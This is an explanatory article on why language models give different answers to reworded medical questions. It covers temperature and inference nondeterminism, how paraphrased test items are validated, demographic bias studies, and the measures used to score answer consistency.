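# Why language models give different medical answers to the same question, and whether consistency scores reward overconfidence

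## How a model produces a medical answer, and what can make it change

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Patients and clinicians put medical questions to chatbots that run on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The answers can change with the wording of the question, even when the difference in wording is medically irrelevant. To check for this, researchers ask the same question several times or in several ways and calculate a consistency score from how often the answers agree. People disagree about whether a high score is a good sign.

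In this invented example, a man asks a model: "My mother is 70 and takes apixaban. Is it safe for her to take ibuprofen for a few days for knee pain?" The model replies that a short course with food is usually fine. His sister then sends the same message with "risky" in place of "safe". This time the model replies that their mother should avoid ibuprofen and try paracetamol first, because taking ibuprofen with apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, raises the risk of bleeding. The second reply is the standard advice.

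For *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,614 pairs of such questions from patients, based on clinical trial abstracts. They varied whether a question leaned positive or negative and whether it used technical or plain language. Eight models answered from the same expert-picked documents, so better evidence for one answer could not explain a difference within a pair. According to the summary in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026), the framing could still produce contradictory answers.

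### From prompt to answer

A model has no stored reply to the apixaban question. It splits the prompt (the text a user sends) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a weighted random choice among the tokens, adds the winner to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

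Suppose that, at the decisive point in the reply to the daughter, only two tokens matter: "avoid" with probability 0.6 and "fine" with 0.4, at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "avoid" to 0.69, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.55. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, and every rerun of the daughter's message produces "avoid".

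None of this prevents a change of wording from changing the answer, because every token in the prompt affects the scores. If the son's word "safe" lowers the probability of "avoid" from 0.60 to 0.45, the share of "avoid" replies falls from 60% to 45% at temperature 1, but from 100% to zero at temperature 0, where he gets "fine" on every run. A tester who uses only temperature 0 therefore sees two firm, opposite answers and cannot tell that "avoid" and "fine" had similar probabilities under both wordings.

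The useful quantity is therefore the *answer distribution*, the probability that a model would give each possible answer to one fixed prompt. It differs from the next-token probabilities, since a written reply runs to hundreds of tokens and many different texts carry the same advice. For example, a reply that opens with "avoid" may give the same advice as one that opens with "paracetamol". The two are closer for multiple-choice questions, where the answer can be a single letter whose probability a tester can read directly, but they can still differ. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Taking the option letter with the highest probability gave 51.8% accuracy for the version with 4 billion parameters and 64.5% for the one with 27 billion, which was better than every style of prompting they tried. Some of the errors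 in the written answers evidently arose when the model went from those probabilities to written text.

Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical text when a prompt is rerun. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a last digit can decide which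 one the model picks. Code that kept the order fixed made all 1,000 texts identical but ran more slowly.

How much this matters for a medical test depends on the model and the length of its answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it has less effect on models whose probabilities sit near 0 or 1 and on models that write short answers. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning first are affected more. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early on grew into different reasoning and sometimes a different result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. That is far more than the Feynman example suggests, and it's a good reason to measure each model's rerun variation instead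 of assuming it is negligible.

Some of the newest models limit which settings a tester can change. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities when the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, always reasons first. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot switch off that model's reasoning either. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 already ignored the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. The practical way to learn GPT-6 Astra's answer distribution is to send the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

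### Six changes, one of which should matter

A tester can do six things to the apixaban question.

| Change | Example | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun it | Send exactly the same text again | No |
| Reword it | "Risky" in place of "safe" | No |
| Change the format | Offer four lettered options, or reverse their order | No |
| Assign a role | Begin with "You are an experienced pharmacist" | No |
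| Add an irrelevant detail | Mention that the mother drives a blue car | No |
| Change a clinical fact | Replace apixaban with a vitamin D tablet | Yes |

A role may reasonably change the tone or the amount of detail, but the drugs interact in the same way whoever gives the advice.

In practice, several of the changes in the "No" rows do affect answers. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues in which phrasing shifted clinical performance by 8–50% and the order of the information shifted it by 5–18%. The study tested variants of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, so its figures don't necessarily describe current systems. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that prompt format affected MedGemma's accuracy, which fell by 5.7% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and by 11.9% when they put worked examples in the prompt. The worked examples also raised the model's bias towards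 options in particular positions from 0.14 to 0.47.

Stronger models change their answers less when a prompt is reworded. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tests models that read medical images along with text, and measures agreement across prompts with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a test with long patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964, GPT-5 0.947 and MedGemma 0.671. Janus-Pro, an open model, scored 0.046 in a separate test with a different set-up.

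Telling an irrelevant detail from a clinical fact takes medical judgement. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" look nearly identical but mean opposite things. A patient's sex, age or ancestry is harder still to judge, because it should affect some decisions but shouldn't affect others. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) took 500 physician-checked emergency cases and ran each one with 32 different sociodemographic labels and once with no label, asking the same four questions about care every time. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5's steadiness under rewording on the imaging test therefore doesn't carry over to every other row of the table.

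### Consistent, accurate, calibrated, humble

*Consistency* is agreement among answers, and it has two forms. *Repeatability* is agreement when the same prompt runs again, and *wording consistency* is agreement across *meaning-preserving variants*, which are rewordings that leave every clinically relevant fact unchanged. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with "70% sure" are correct. *Epistemic humility* is broader than calibration. A model shows it by expressing appropriate confidence, naming the alternatives that are still plausible, asking for missing facts, and declining to answer when that is warranted.

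Imagine three models that each answer 100 two-option questions, with every question in five wordings.

| | Questions with the same answer to all five wordings | Answers that are right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60% | 95% |
| Model B | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Model C | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Model C answers four of the five wordings correctly on every question. Its answers are right more often than the other models', and a user who asked all five ways and took the majority answer would always be right, but a consistency score ranks it last. Models A and B tie on consistency and accuracy, and both make a *stable error*, the same wrong answer to every wording, on 40 questions. Model A attaches 95% confidence to those errors, which is *overconfidence*. Model B states a lower confidence, which warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. Model B is calibrated, but it may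 still lack humility. If it writes "60%" under each answer and never mentions that a kidney test would settle the matter, it leaves out the most useful thing it could tell the patient.

Real models can also be consistent or confident without being accurate. Among the small open models in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 had the highest consistency and the lowest accuracy (between 33.0% and 43.5% on three sets of medical questions), a pattern the paper calls "reliably wrong". Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models and found that confidence was only weakly aligned with accuracy and that many models stayed overconfident even when they performed relatively poorly. Neither result covers the frontier systems of 2026.

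### Two reasons to be unsure

A model or a doctor can be unsure about ibuprofen for two reasons. The first is missing knowledge. The person asking didn't mention whether the mother has ever had a stomach ulcer, and the model may have learned the guidance on apixaban poorly. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, and it would shrink if someone supplied either piece of information.

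The other kind of uncertainty remains even when all the available facts are known. Two patients with the same records can take the same tablets, and only one may bleed. Statisticians call this uncertainty *aleatoric*. Medicine also has many questions that no trial has answered. Strictly, these are cases of missing knowledge, since a trial could be run one day, but for someone who needs advice today they are effectively aleatoric, because neither questioning the patient nor searching the literature will settle them.

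Missing knowledge should prompt a question, a test or a search, while any uncertainty that remains should be stated honestly as odds. A 60/40 split in a model's answers does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. The split could reflect a real balance of risks, a gap in what the model learned, or just two habits of phrasing in its training text.

### The dispute over consistency

In early 2026 Mahmud Omar, the physician who led the GPT-5 retest, argued for measuring variation in models' answers. His post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *There is no METR for medical AI*, after an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His group had changed only the demographic label on otherwise identical patients, across nine models and 1.7 million outputs, and reported that marginalised groups received mental health referrals at six to seven times the clinically indicated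 rate. He argued that an accuracy test would miss this, because a model could score 95% on medical questions and still treat identical patients differently. His group's test compares a model's answers with one another, so it needs no agreed correct answer. Omar granted that some demographic differences in care are appropriate, but said the ones he found were far too large to be justified in that way.

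The argument is strong. Groups can be compared without an answer key, but a "clinically indicated rate" is a kind of answer key, and so is any judgement about which differences are appropriate.

A commenter, whom Omar addresses as Charlie, doubted that medical knowledge is firm enough for such tests. He estimated that medicine has nothing close to a good answer for three-quarters or more of its questions, and said it has too few randomised trials to be confident about a particular patient. He also said that medical decisions depend on values, and speculated that a model takes on different personas, with different values, depending on the prompt. He explained the variation by suggesting that the model has "an extremely wide prior on the correct answer" and more or less picks from it at random. A prior is the spread of belief over the possible answers before the evidence comes in, so this explanation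 is called the *broad-prior hypothesis*. On that basis he warned, though he was "not at all confident" of this, that benchmarking the consistency of *point answers*, single answers with no statement of how likely they are to be right, might make models less humble about what they know.

His explanation and his warning can each be right without the other. If a model picked answers at random from one fixed spread, its advice would vary evenly across groups of patients. Omar reports differences in a steady direction, so in those cases the spread itself must change with the patient's label. Random picking may still explain the changes that come from ordinary rewording, and experiments that compare reruns with rewordings can test this. The warning rests on much weaker assumptions, because a model split 60/40 between two answers can always give the likelier one and earn a perfect consistency score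 without knowing any more about medicine.

Omar's own plan partly addresses this concern. His funding proposal, *The missing safety net for medical AI*, lists calibration alongside accuracy and bias among the scores for a public leaderboard, which should expose a model that became more consistent only by becoming overconfident. Single answers are a poor test even for Omar's purpose, though neither man spells this out. If a model's answers split 60/40 between two options, two identical patients will get different advice nearly half the time, even though the model treats them alike. Distinguishing this from real unequal treatment takes repeated runs for each patient.

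## Rewording a medical question without changing its meaning

A rewording that alters the medical facts makes a consistency test invalid. Suppose a tester rewrites the apixaban question so that the mother wants ibuprofen "every day" instead of "for a few days", and the model replies with a stronger warning. The model is right to change its answer, because longer use carries a greater risk of bleeding, but the change lowers its consistency score. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would score better. Testers therefore need to check that their rewordings preserve the medical facts before they run any model on them.

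### Why similar text can mean the opposite

The cheapest check is a similarity score. Software turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In the simplest version, each number in a vector is the count of one word. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" share three of their four words, so they score 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. "Patient has chest pain" and "his chest hurts" share one word and score 0.29. A tester who kept only the high-scoring pairs would keep the rewording that reverses the meaning and discard the one that preserves it.

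Most current software uses embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes, and these do place "pain" and "hurts" close together. But the two sentences about chest pain still share the same patient, symptom and body part, and Alkaeed and colleagues warn that embeddings often miss negation, timing and severity. A strict cut-off helps only partly. They cite a study in which Jin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and kept only rewrites with a similarity above 0.84. Human readers found that 3% of those still changed the meaning. If a model changes 6% of its answers, faulty variants could account for half of the changes.

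Another option is to compare the medical concepts in the two versions. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) counts the concepts that a rewritten note omits or adds. This catches a missing drug, but a bare list of concepts would not show that "denies chest pain" had become "chest pain", because "chest pain" would be on both lists.

A language model that reads both versions can handle negation better. For *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question and a language-model judge filtered them. The judge rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases built on a negation. A radiologist would look for the same thing to answer "Is there fluid in the lung?" and "Is the lung clear of fluid?", but the correct answers are opposite. A tester who compares only "yes" and "no" would wrongly record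 a contradiction.

### Checking 2,000 rewordings

Alkaeed and colleagues combined several checks. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and half from a set called DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each question in ten ways:

- expanding abbreviations, or introducing them
- replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, or the reverse
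- reordering the sentence, or switching between active and passive voice
- rephrasing the final question
- changing the documentation style or the layout
- trimming redundant words

GPT-4o-mini had instructions not to change numbers, units, negations, timing, the side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. The answer options kept their wording and order. If a rewrite was nearly identical to the original or to another variant, the software requested a new one, up to three times. This text similarity check is useful because a variant identical to the original would pass every later check and make the tested model look more consistent than it is.

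The next step was a two-way entailment test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A 70-year-old woman takes apixaban" entails "an older woman takes a blood thinner", but the second doesn't entail the first, since the woman might be 80 and take warfarin. A one-way test would accept this rewording even though it omits her exact age and the name of the drug.

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the test with three natural language inference models, which take a pair of texts and output the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For an original question *p* and a variant *p′*, a model passed the variant if

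P(*p* entails *p′*) ≥ 0.85 and P(*p′* entails *p*) ≥ 0.85

and if the probability of a contradiction stayed below a set limit in both directions. A variant survived if at least two of the three models passed it.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged the remaining variants, with instructions to reject any that changed the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, recorded findings or overall clinical context. One licensed clinician reviewed the same variants over three weeks without seeing the models' verdicts, then rechecked the ones the models had rejected.

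| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini wrote | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Entailment test passed | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Judges accepted | 878 | 875 | 1,753 |
| Clinician accepted (final set) | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

The judges rejected 23 variants, and the clinician reinstated 8 of them. The clinician rejected 15 of the 1,776, so about 99% of the variants that passed the entailment test preserved the meaning.

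This is good evidence that few bad variants got through, but it doesn't show how many good ones the procedure removed. The entailment test rejected 224 variants, and Alkaeed and colleagues describe no audit of them. If many were fair rewordings in everyday language that the inference models wrongly rejected, the final set is too easy and every tested model looks more consistent than it would in real use. A clinician could check this by reading a random sample of 50 rejected variants.

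The judges' verdicts are also weaker evidence than the clinician's. Alkaeed and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold partly because it agreed well with the judges, so the judges' later approval isn't an independent check. MedLLaMA3 was also both a judge and one of the models they later tested. The clinician's review avoids both problems, but only one clinician did it, and they acknowledge that they cannot say how often a second would have disagreed.

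A smaller team could use a lighter version. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a non-medical study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, two language models judged each rewrite separately, and either could reject it. They kept 262 of 285 rewrites. The authors read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. They did not repair rejected rewrites, and they did not use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. Ignoring those answers is a practice worth copying, because a tester who knows which rewordings changed the answer will be tempted to reject or keep them for that reason.

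### When the wording says something about the asker

Some rewordings keep every fact about the patient but change who seems to be asking. "70F on apixaban" suggests a clinician, and "my mum's on apixaban" suggests a relative. A model may adjust its reply accordingly, which is one possible reason its answers change. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a relative needs plainer language and a clinician can check kidney function before deciding. But whether ibuprofen is a good idea for this patient should not depend on who is asking. It is therefore fairer to compare the recommendations than the whole replies.

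Everyday language is less precise than medical language. "Blood thinner" covers warfarin, apixaban and, in common speech, aspirin. A fair plain-language version of a question keeps the drug's name and simplifies the words around it.

Typing errors usually don't change a question's meaning, but some drug names differ by only a few letters. Hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. A dropped decimal point turns 0.5 mg into 5 mg. A question with typing errors is a fair variant of the original only if the errors leave names, numbers and negations intact. There is little evidence on how well models handle typing errors in medicine. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) concludes that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier software did, though they can still misread unusual slang and dialect.

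Tone is harder to change on its own, because a confident tone usually comes with an opinion. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when prompts presented someone else's opinion assertively, and it advises users to hedge. But adding "I'm certain this is gout" to a question about a sore toe changes its meaning by introducing a claim, which perhaps deserves some weight if the speaker is a doctor. Whether a wrong claim changes a model's answer is worth testing separately.

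Changing the role a prompt gives the model doesn't change the medical question, but it can change the answer. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) changed the model's role from "physician" to "oncologist" in prompts about cancer patients, at temperature 0. GPT-4 gave the same yes-or-no recommendation in 94–98% of cases, depending on the question, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B did so in 84–88%. Asking three questions in one prompt instead of separately had a larger effect. Across four models, 79–89% of recommendations stayed the same. These models are old, but roles still affect some newer ones. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) studied four systems that read pathology images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but a single persona line significantly shifted the accuracy of one system, Qwen3-VL.

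### How medical students responded to the same changes

A change that sways a model might also sway a doctor, so Gourabathina and colleagues compared the two. They took 200 cases from cancer records with patient messages, Reddit posts, and exam or dermatology vignettes, and made altered versions, for 800 texts in total. For the cancer and Reddit cases, Llama-3-8B swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedging words (the "uncertain" version), or added exclamations and intensifiers (the "colorful" version). For the vignettes, GPT-4 simulated a conversation between a doctor and the patient, then summarised the patient's replies.

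Each text came with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered every question three times. Three medical students from a group of 36, whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered the questions for each text. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison between versions also reflects differences between students, who agreed with one another only modestly.

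The students let patients manage at home much more often than the models did. Gourabathina and colleagues measured consistency under the gender and style changes using mutual information, which is how much a decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the changed one. The students scored significantly higher on nearly every comparison, and the researchers conclude that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style.

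That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because mutual information is low for anyone who gives nearly the same answer to every case. A model that recommends home care in 5% of cases and never changes an answer when the wording changes would have a mutual information of 0.20 (with natural logarithms). A student who recommends home care in 40% of cases and switches on one case in ten, equally often in each direction, would get 0.35. The student would score as more consistent despite changing more answers. The tested models were one-sided in this way, almost never recommending home care and nearly always recommending tests or referrals.

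The students' answers also seem to have changed a lot. On home care for the cancer patients, the students' majority matched the models' majority in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the "colorful" ones. Most of the models almost never recommended home care for these patients even in the original cases, so most of that rise must have come from students who stopped recommending it.

The answers may have changed because the rewrites added content. In one original message, a woman on chemotherapy says she felt lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up. In the "colorful" version, she adds that she is seriously worried and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the "uncertain" version, she says she thinks she might have almost passed out, suggests low blood pressure as a cause and proposes drinking water. On average, the colorful and uncertain versions were 45–62% longer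 than the originals. A student or a model could reasonably respond to the added content, so some of the changed answers may not be errors.

The summaries have the same problem. They led students to recommend home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations stayed similar. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated text may hide or omit relevant details, and the example they print supports this. The original describes a 45-year-old man with a facial rash whose flaking returned a few days after he used moisturiser. The summary leaves out his age, his sex and the return of the flaking, and adds that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentioned. Because each text contains details missing from the other, the pair would fail a strict entailment test in both directions.

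### Changing who the patient is

Swapping "man" for "woman" changes a fact, so it never preserves the question's meaning. It belongs in a separate test of whether the changed fact is a good reason for different care.

| Attribute | Should not affect | May properly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Whether to splint a broken finger | The dose of apixaban, since being 80 or over is one criterion for reducing it in atrial fibrillation |
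| Sex | Whether to avoid ibuprofen with apixaban | Whether to test for pregnancy before an abdominal CT scan |
| Ancestry | Whether pneumonia needs antibiotics | Whether to run a genetic test before prescribing carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug |
| Housing | Whether chest pain needs a heart tracing | Whether the patient has somewhere safe to recover |
| Income | Whether a head injury needs a scan | Which of two equally good drugs to choose, if the patient pays |

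A tester should fill in a table like this before running the models, because it's easy to invent a clinical reason for a difference afterwards. Researchers can also avoid the difficult cases. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, and any mention of pregnancy, menstruation or sex-specific organs. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) treated age as part of the clinical picture and varied only labels such as race, income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation.

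In a later study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 model to write 100 gastroenterology cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. The team ran each case with no sociodemographic label and with each of 33 labels. Ten models answered four questions about each version: whether the bowel disease was functional (with no visible disease to explain the symptoms), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer them for mental health care. This produced 136,000 responses.

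The largest and most frequent differences were in mental health care. The odds that the models recommended it were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for unlabelled patients (95% confidence interval 1.33–1.99), 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for unemployed patients. If the models recommended mental health care for 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they recommended it for 29% of Black unhoused patients.

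Each label had 1,000 responses per question, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences of this size. It is harder to tell whether the differences are unjustified, because someone who has lost a home or a job may well benefit from a mental health assessment, and the study does not establish how often such patients should get one. Some labels also combined several attributes, so comparing a Black transgender woman with an unlabelled patient cannot show which part of the label made the difference. Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the attributes systematically might reveal more, and that they did not test whether a different prompt would change the results.

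These effects are much smaller than the six- to sevenfold difference in Omar's forum post. Part of the gap may come from different baselines. Omar described his figure as a multiple of the clinically indicated rate, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the same result as a comparison between LGBTQIA+ subgroups and other groups. Omar and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the study, which used fewer cases and compared patients with an unlabelled control, found that GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for unhoused patients. Demographic studies should therefore publish the raw percentages for every group so that readers can make their own comparisons.

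### A worked set

A fair variant of a medical question meets these conditions:

- The original implies everything in the variant, and the variant implies everything clinically relevant in the original.
- The variant adds no opinion, symptom, fear or request.
- It asks for the same decision, with the same answer options in the same order if there are any.
- A clinician who has not seen any model's answers agrees that the correct recommendation is the same.

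The rewordings in this section start from a more detailed version of the apixaban question: "My mother is 70 and takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. Her left knee has hurt for three days. She has never had a stomach ulcer. Is it safe for her to take ibuprofen for a few days?" The added details do not change the standard advice to avoid ibuprofen.

| Variant | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "70-year-old woman on apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Left knee pain for 3 days. No history of gastric ulcer. Is ibuprofen safe for a few days?" | Accept | The language is clinical, but every medical fact is there. The explanation may become more technical. |
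| "Is it safe for my mother to take ibuprofen for a few days? Her left knee has hurt for three days. She is 70, has never had a stomach ulcer, and takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day." | Accept | Only the order has changed. |
| The original, ending "Would it be risky for her to take ibuprofen for a few days?" | Accept | The decision is the same, but "yes" now means the opposite, so the tester must compare the advice. |
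| "my mum is 70 and takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. her left nee has hurt for three days, shes never had a stomach ulcer. is it safe for her to take ibuprofen for a few days" | Accept | The errors leave the drug names, numbers and "never" intact. |
| The original, with "takes a blood thinner" in place of the drug and dose | Reject | The original implies this version, but this version doesn't imply the original. A good reply might ask which drug she takes. |
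| The original, with "I don't think she's ever had a stomach ulcer, but I'm not certain" | Reject | The hedge turns a known history into an unknown one, which matters for bleeding risk. |

The two rejected versions are still useful in a separate test. Each leaves out something a careful clinician would want to know, so a tester can check whether the model asks for it.

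## Measuring how much the answers change

Suppose a tester asks a model a multiple-choice question in its original wording and four rewordings. The model answers A to the original and B, B, B and A to the rewordings. How much the answers changed depends on how the tester counts the changes. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same models differently.

### Five ways to score A, B, B, B, A

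The simplest measure is *majority agreement*, the share of answers that match the most common one:

agreement = (answers that match the most common answer) / (all answers)

B appears three times out of five, so the agreement is 0.60. A stricter measure is the share of questions that get the same answer every time. This question does not, so it adds nothing to the share.

Majority agreement takes no account of how the remaining answers are spread. The answers A, B, B, B, C also score 0.60, although they include three different options. *Entropy* separates the two cases. If p_i is the share of answers that chose option *i*, then

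H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 2 bits when four options are equally common. It is 0.97 bits for A, B, B, B, A and 1.37 bits for A, B, B, B, C.

Alkaeed and colleagues use the original wording as a reference point. Their *variation sensitivity* is the share of rewordings that get a different answer from the original:

sensitivity = (rewordings with a different answer from the original) / (all rewordings)

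The original wording got answer A and three of the four rewordings got B, so the sensitivity is 0.75. If one of the wordings that got B had been the original, the same five answers would have given a sensitivity of 0.50. The score therefore depends on which wording is treated as the original, which is a reason to report majority agreement as well.

Their *worst-case instability* also uses the answer key. Each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then

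instability = (highest mark) − (lowest mark)

The result is 1 if the model was right on at least one wording and wrong on at least one other. For the answers A, B, B, B, A, the result is 1 if the correct answer is A or B. If the correct answer is C, the result is 0 because the model was wrong every time.

Agreement scores need a baseline, since some answers match by luck. With five wordings, a model that picked at random would average 0.50 on majority agreement if there were four options and 0.56 if there were three. A score of 0.70 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Five answers are also too few to measure consistency on a single question reliably, because a model whose answers split 60/40 gives five identical answers about 9% of the time.

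A change in accuracy can't replace these measures, because gains and losses cancel out. When Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma to reason step by step, its accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. But of its 4,183 answers, 750 went from right to wrong and 512 went from wrong to right, so correctness changed on 30% of the questions. The shift of 8–50% that Alkaeed and colleagues cite from the 2024 study by Hager and colleagues is also a change in performance, measured on a set of 2,400 cases, so the share of individual answers that changed could have been larger.

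### Sending the same prompt ten times

A tester should measure repeatability before testing rewordings. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a question consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Three larger models, which the paper puts at 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 96–99% of questions at 0.3 and 87–98% at 1.0. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models.

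They gave the larger models only the general knowledge test, so they did not show this for medicine. They ran MedQA's 1,273 test questions only on small models, and consistency varied widely. At temperature 0.3, a medical model called medllama3-v20 was consistent on 96% of the questions and medalpaca-7b on 49%. At 1.0, the figures were 88% and 17%. So a small model can answer medical questions very consistently. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that the larger models' scores may also be inflated, because bigger training sets are more likely to contain the test questions.

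Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers match more often, even though its underlying scores stay the same. In the apixaban example, the model gave "avoid" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" 0.4 at temperature 1. If passing requires at least nine matching answers in ten runs, the question would pass only 5% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the softmax formula raises the probability of "avoid" to 0.79, and the question would pass 36% of the time. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

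The nine-out-of-ten rule is also looser than Pinhanez and colleagues suggest. They treat passing it as equivalent to giving the right answer 99% of the time, but a model that gives one answer to a question 80% of the time would still have a 38% chance of passing. The rule can also miss a bad run. Mixtral, one of the larger models, was consistent on 99% of the general knowledge questions at temperature 0.3, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.093 across the ten runs, compared with 0.001 for the other two large models. One run probably went badly wrong without affecting the consistency score much, because the rule allows one odd answer per question.

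The results tables contain at least one likely mistake. On MMLU-Redux, the Granite models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters have identical figures at all three temperatures, which suggests that someone copied one set of results into the wrong rows. Such a mistake would matter because the paper is about the effect of model size, but the gap between the small and large models is too wide to depend on these figures.

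### Changing the instructions

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 600 questions, running each question once under each of five prompts. MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA supplied 200 questions each. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on a research abstract. The temperature was 0, and replies were limited to ten tokens.

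In the printed examples, the study's five prompts change only the instructions around the clinical question, although the study describes them as five phrasings of the same question. The "original" prompt asks for the correct option, the "simplified" one makes the same request in plainer words, and the "direct" one gives minimal instructions. The "formal" prompt addresses the model as a medical expert, and the "roleplay" prompt tells it that it is a physician taking a licensing exam. The results therefore show how sensitive the models are to instructions and roles, but not how they respond when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words.

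For example, one question was where the blood contains the least oxygen, both before and after exercise. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, correctly chose the coronary sinus under three of the five prompts. It chose the inferior vena cava under the original and roleplay prompts, so its majority agreement was 0.60.

The table gives each model's average majority agreement, followed by the accuracy of its most common answers.

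| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 0.698, 48.0% | 0.730, 53.0% | 0.830, 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.776, 49.0% | 0.774, 55.5% | 0.807, 65.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.888, 40.0% | 0.851, 43.5% | 0.845, 33.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.800, 45.0% | 0.812, 45.5% | 0.825, 42.5% |
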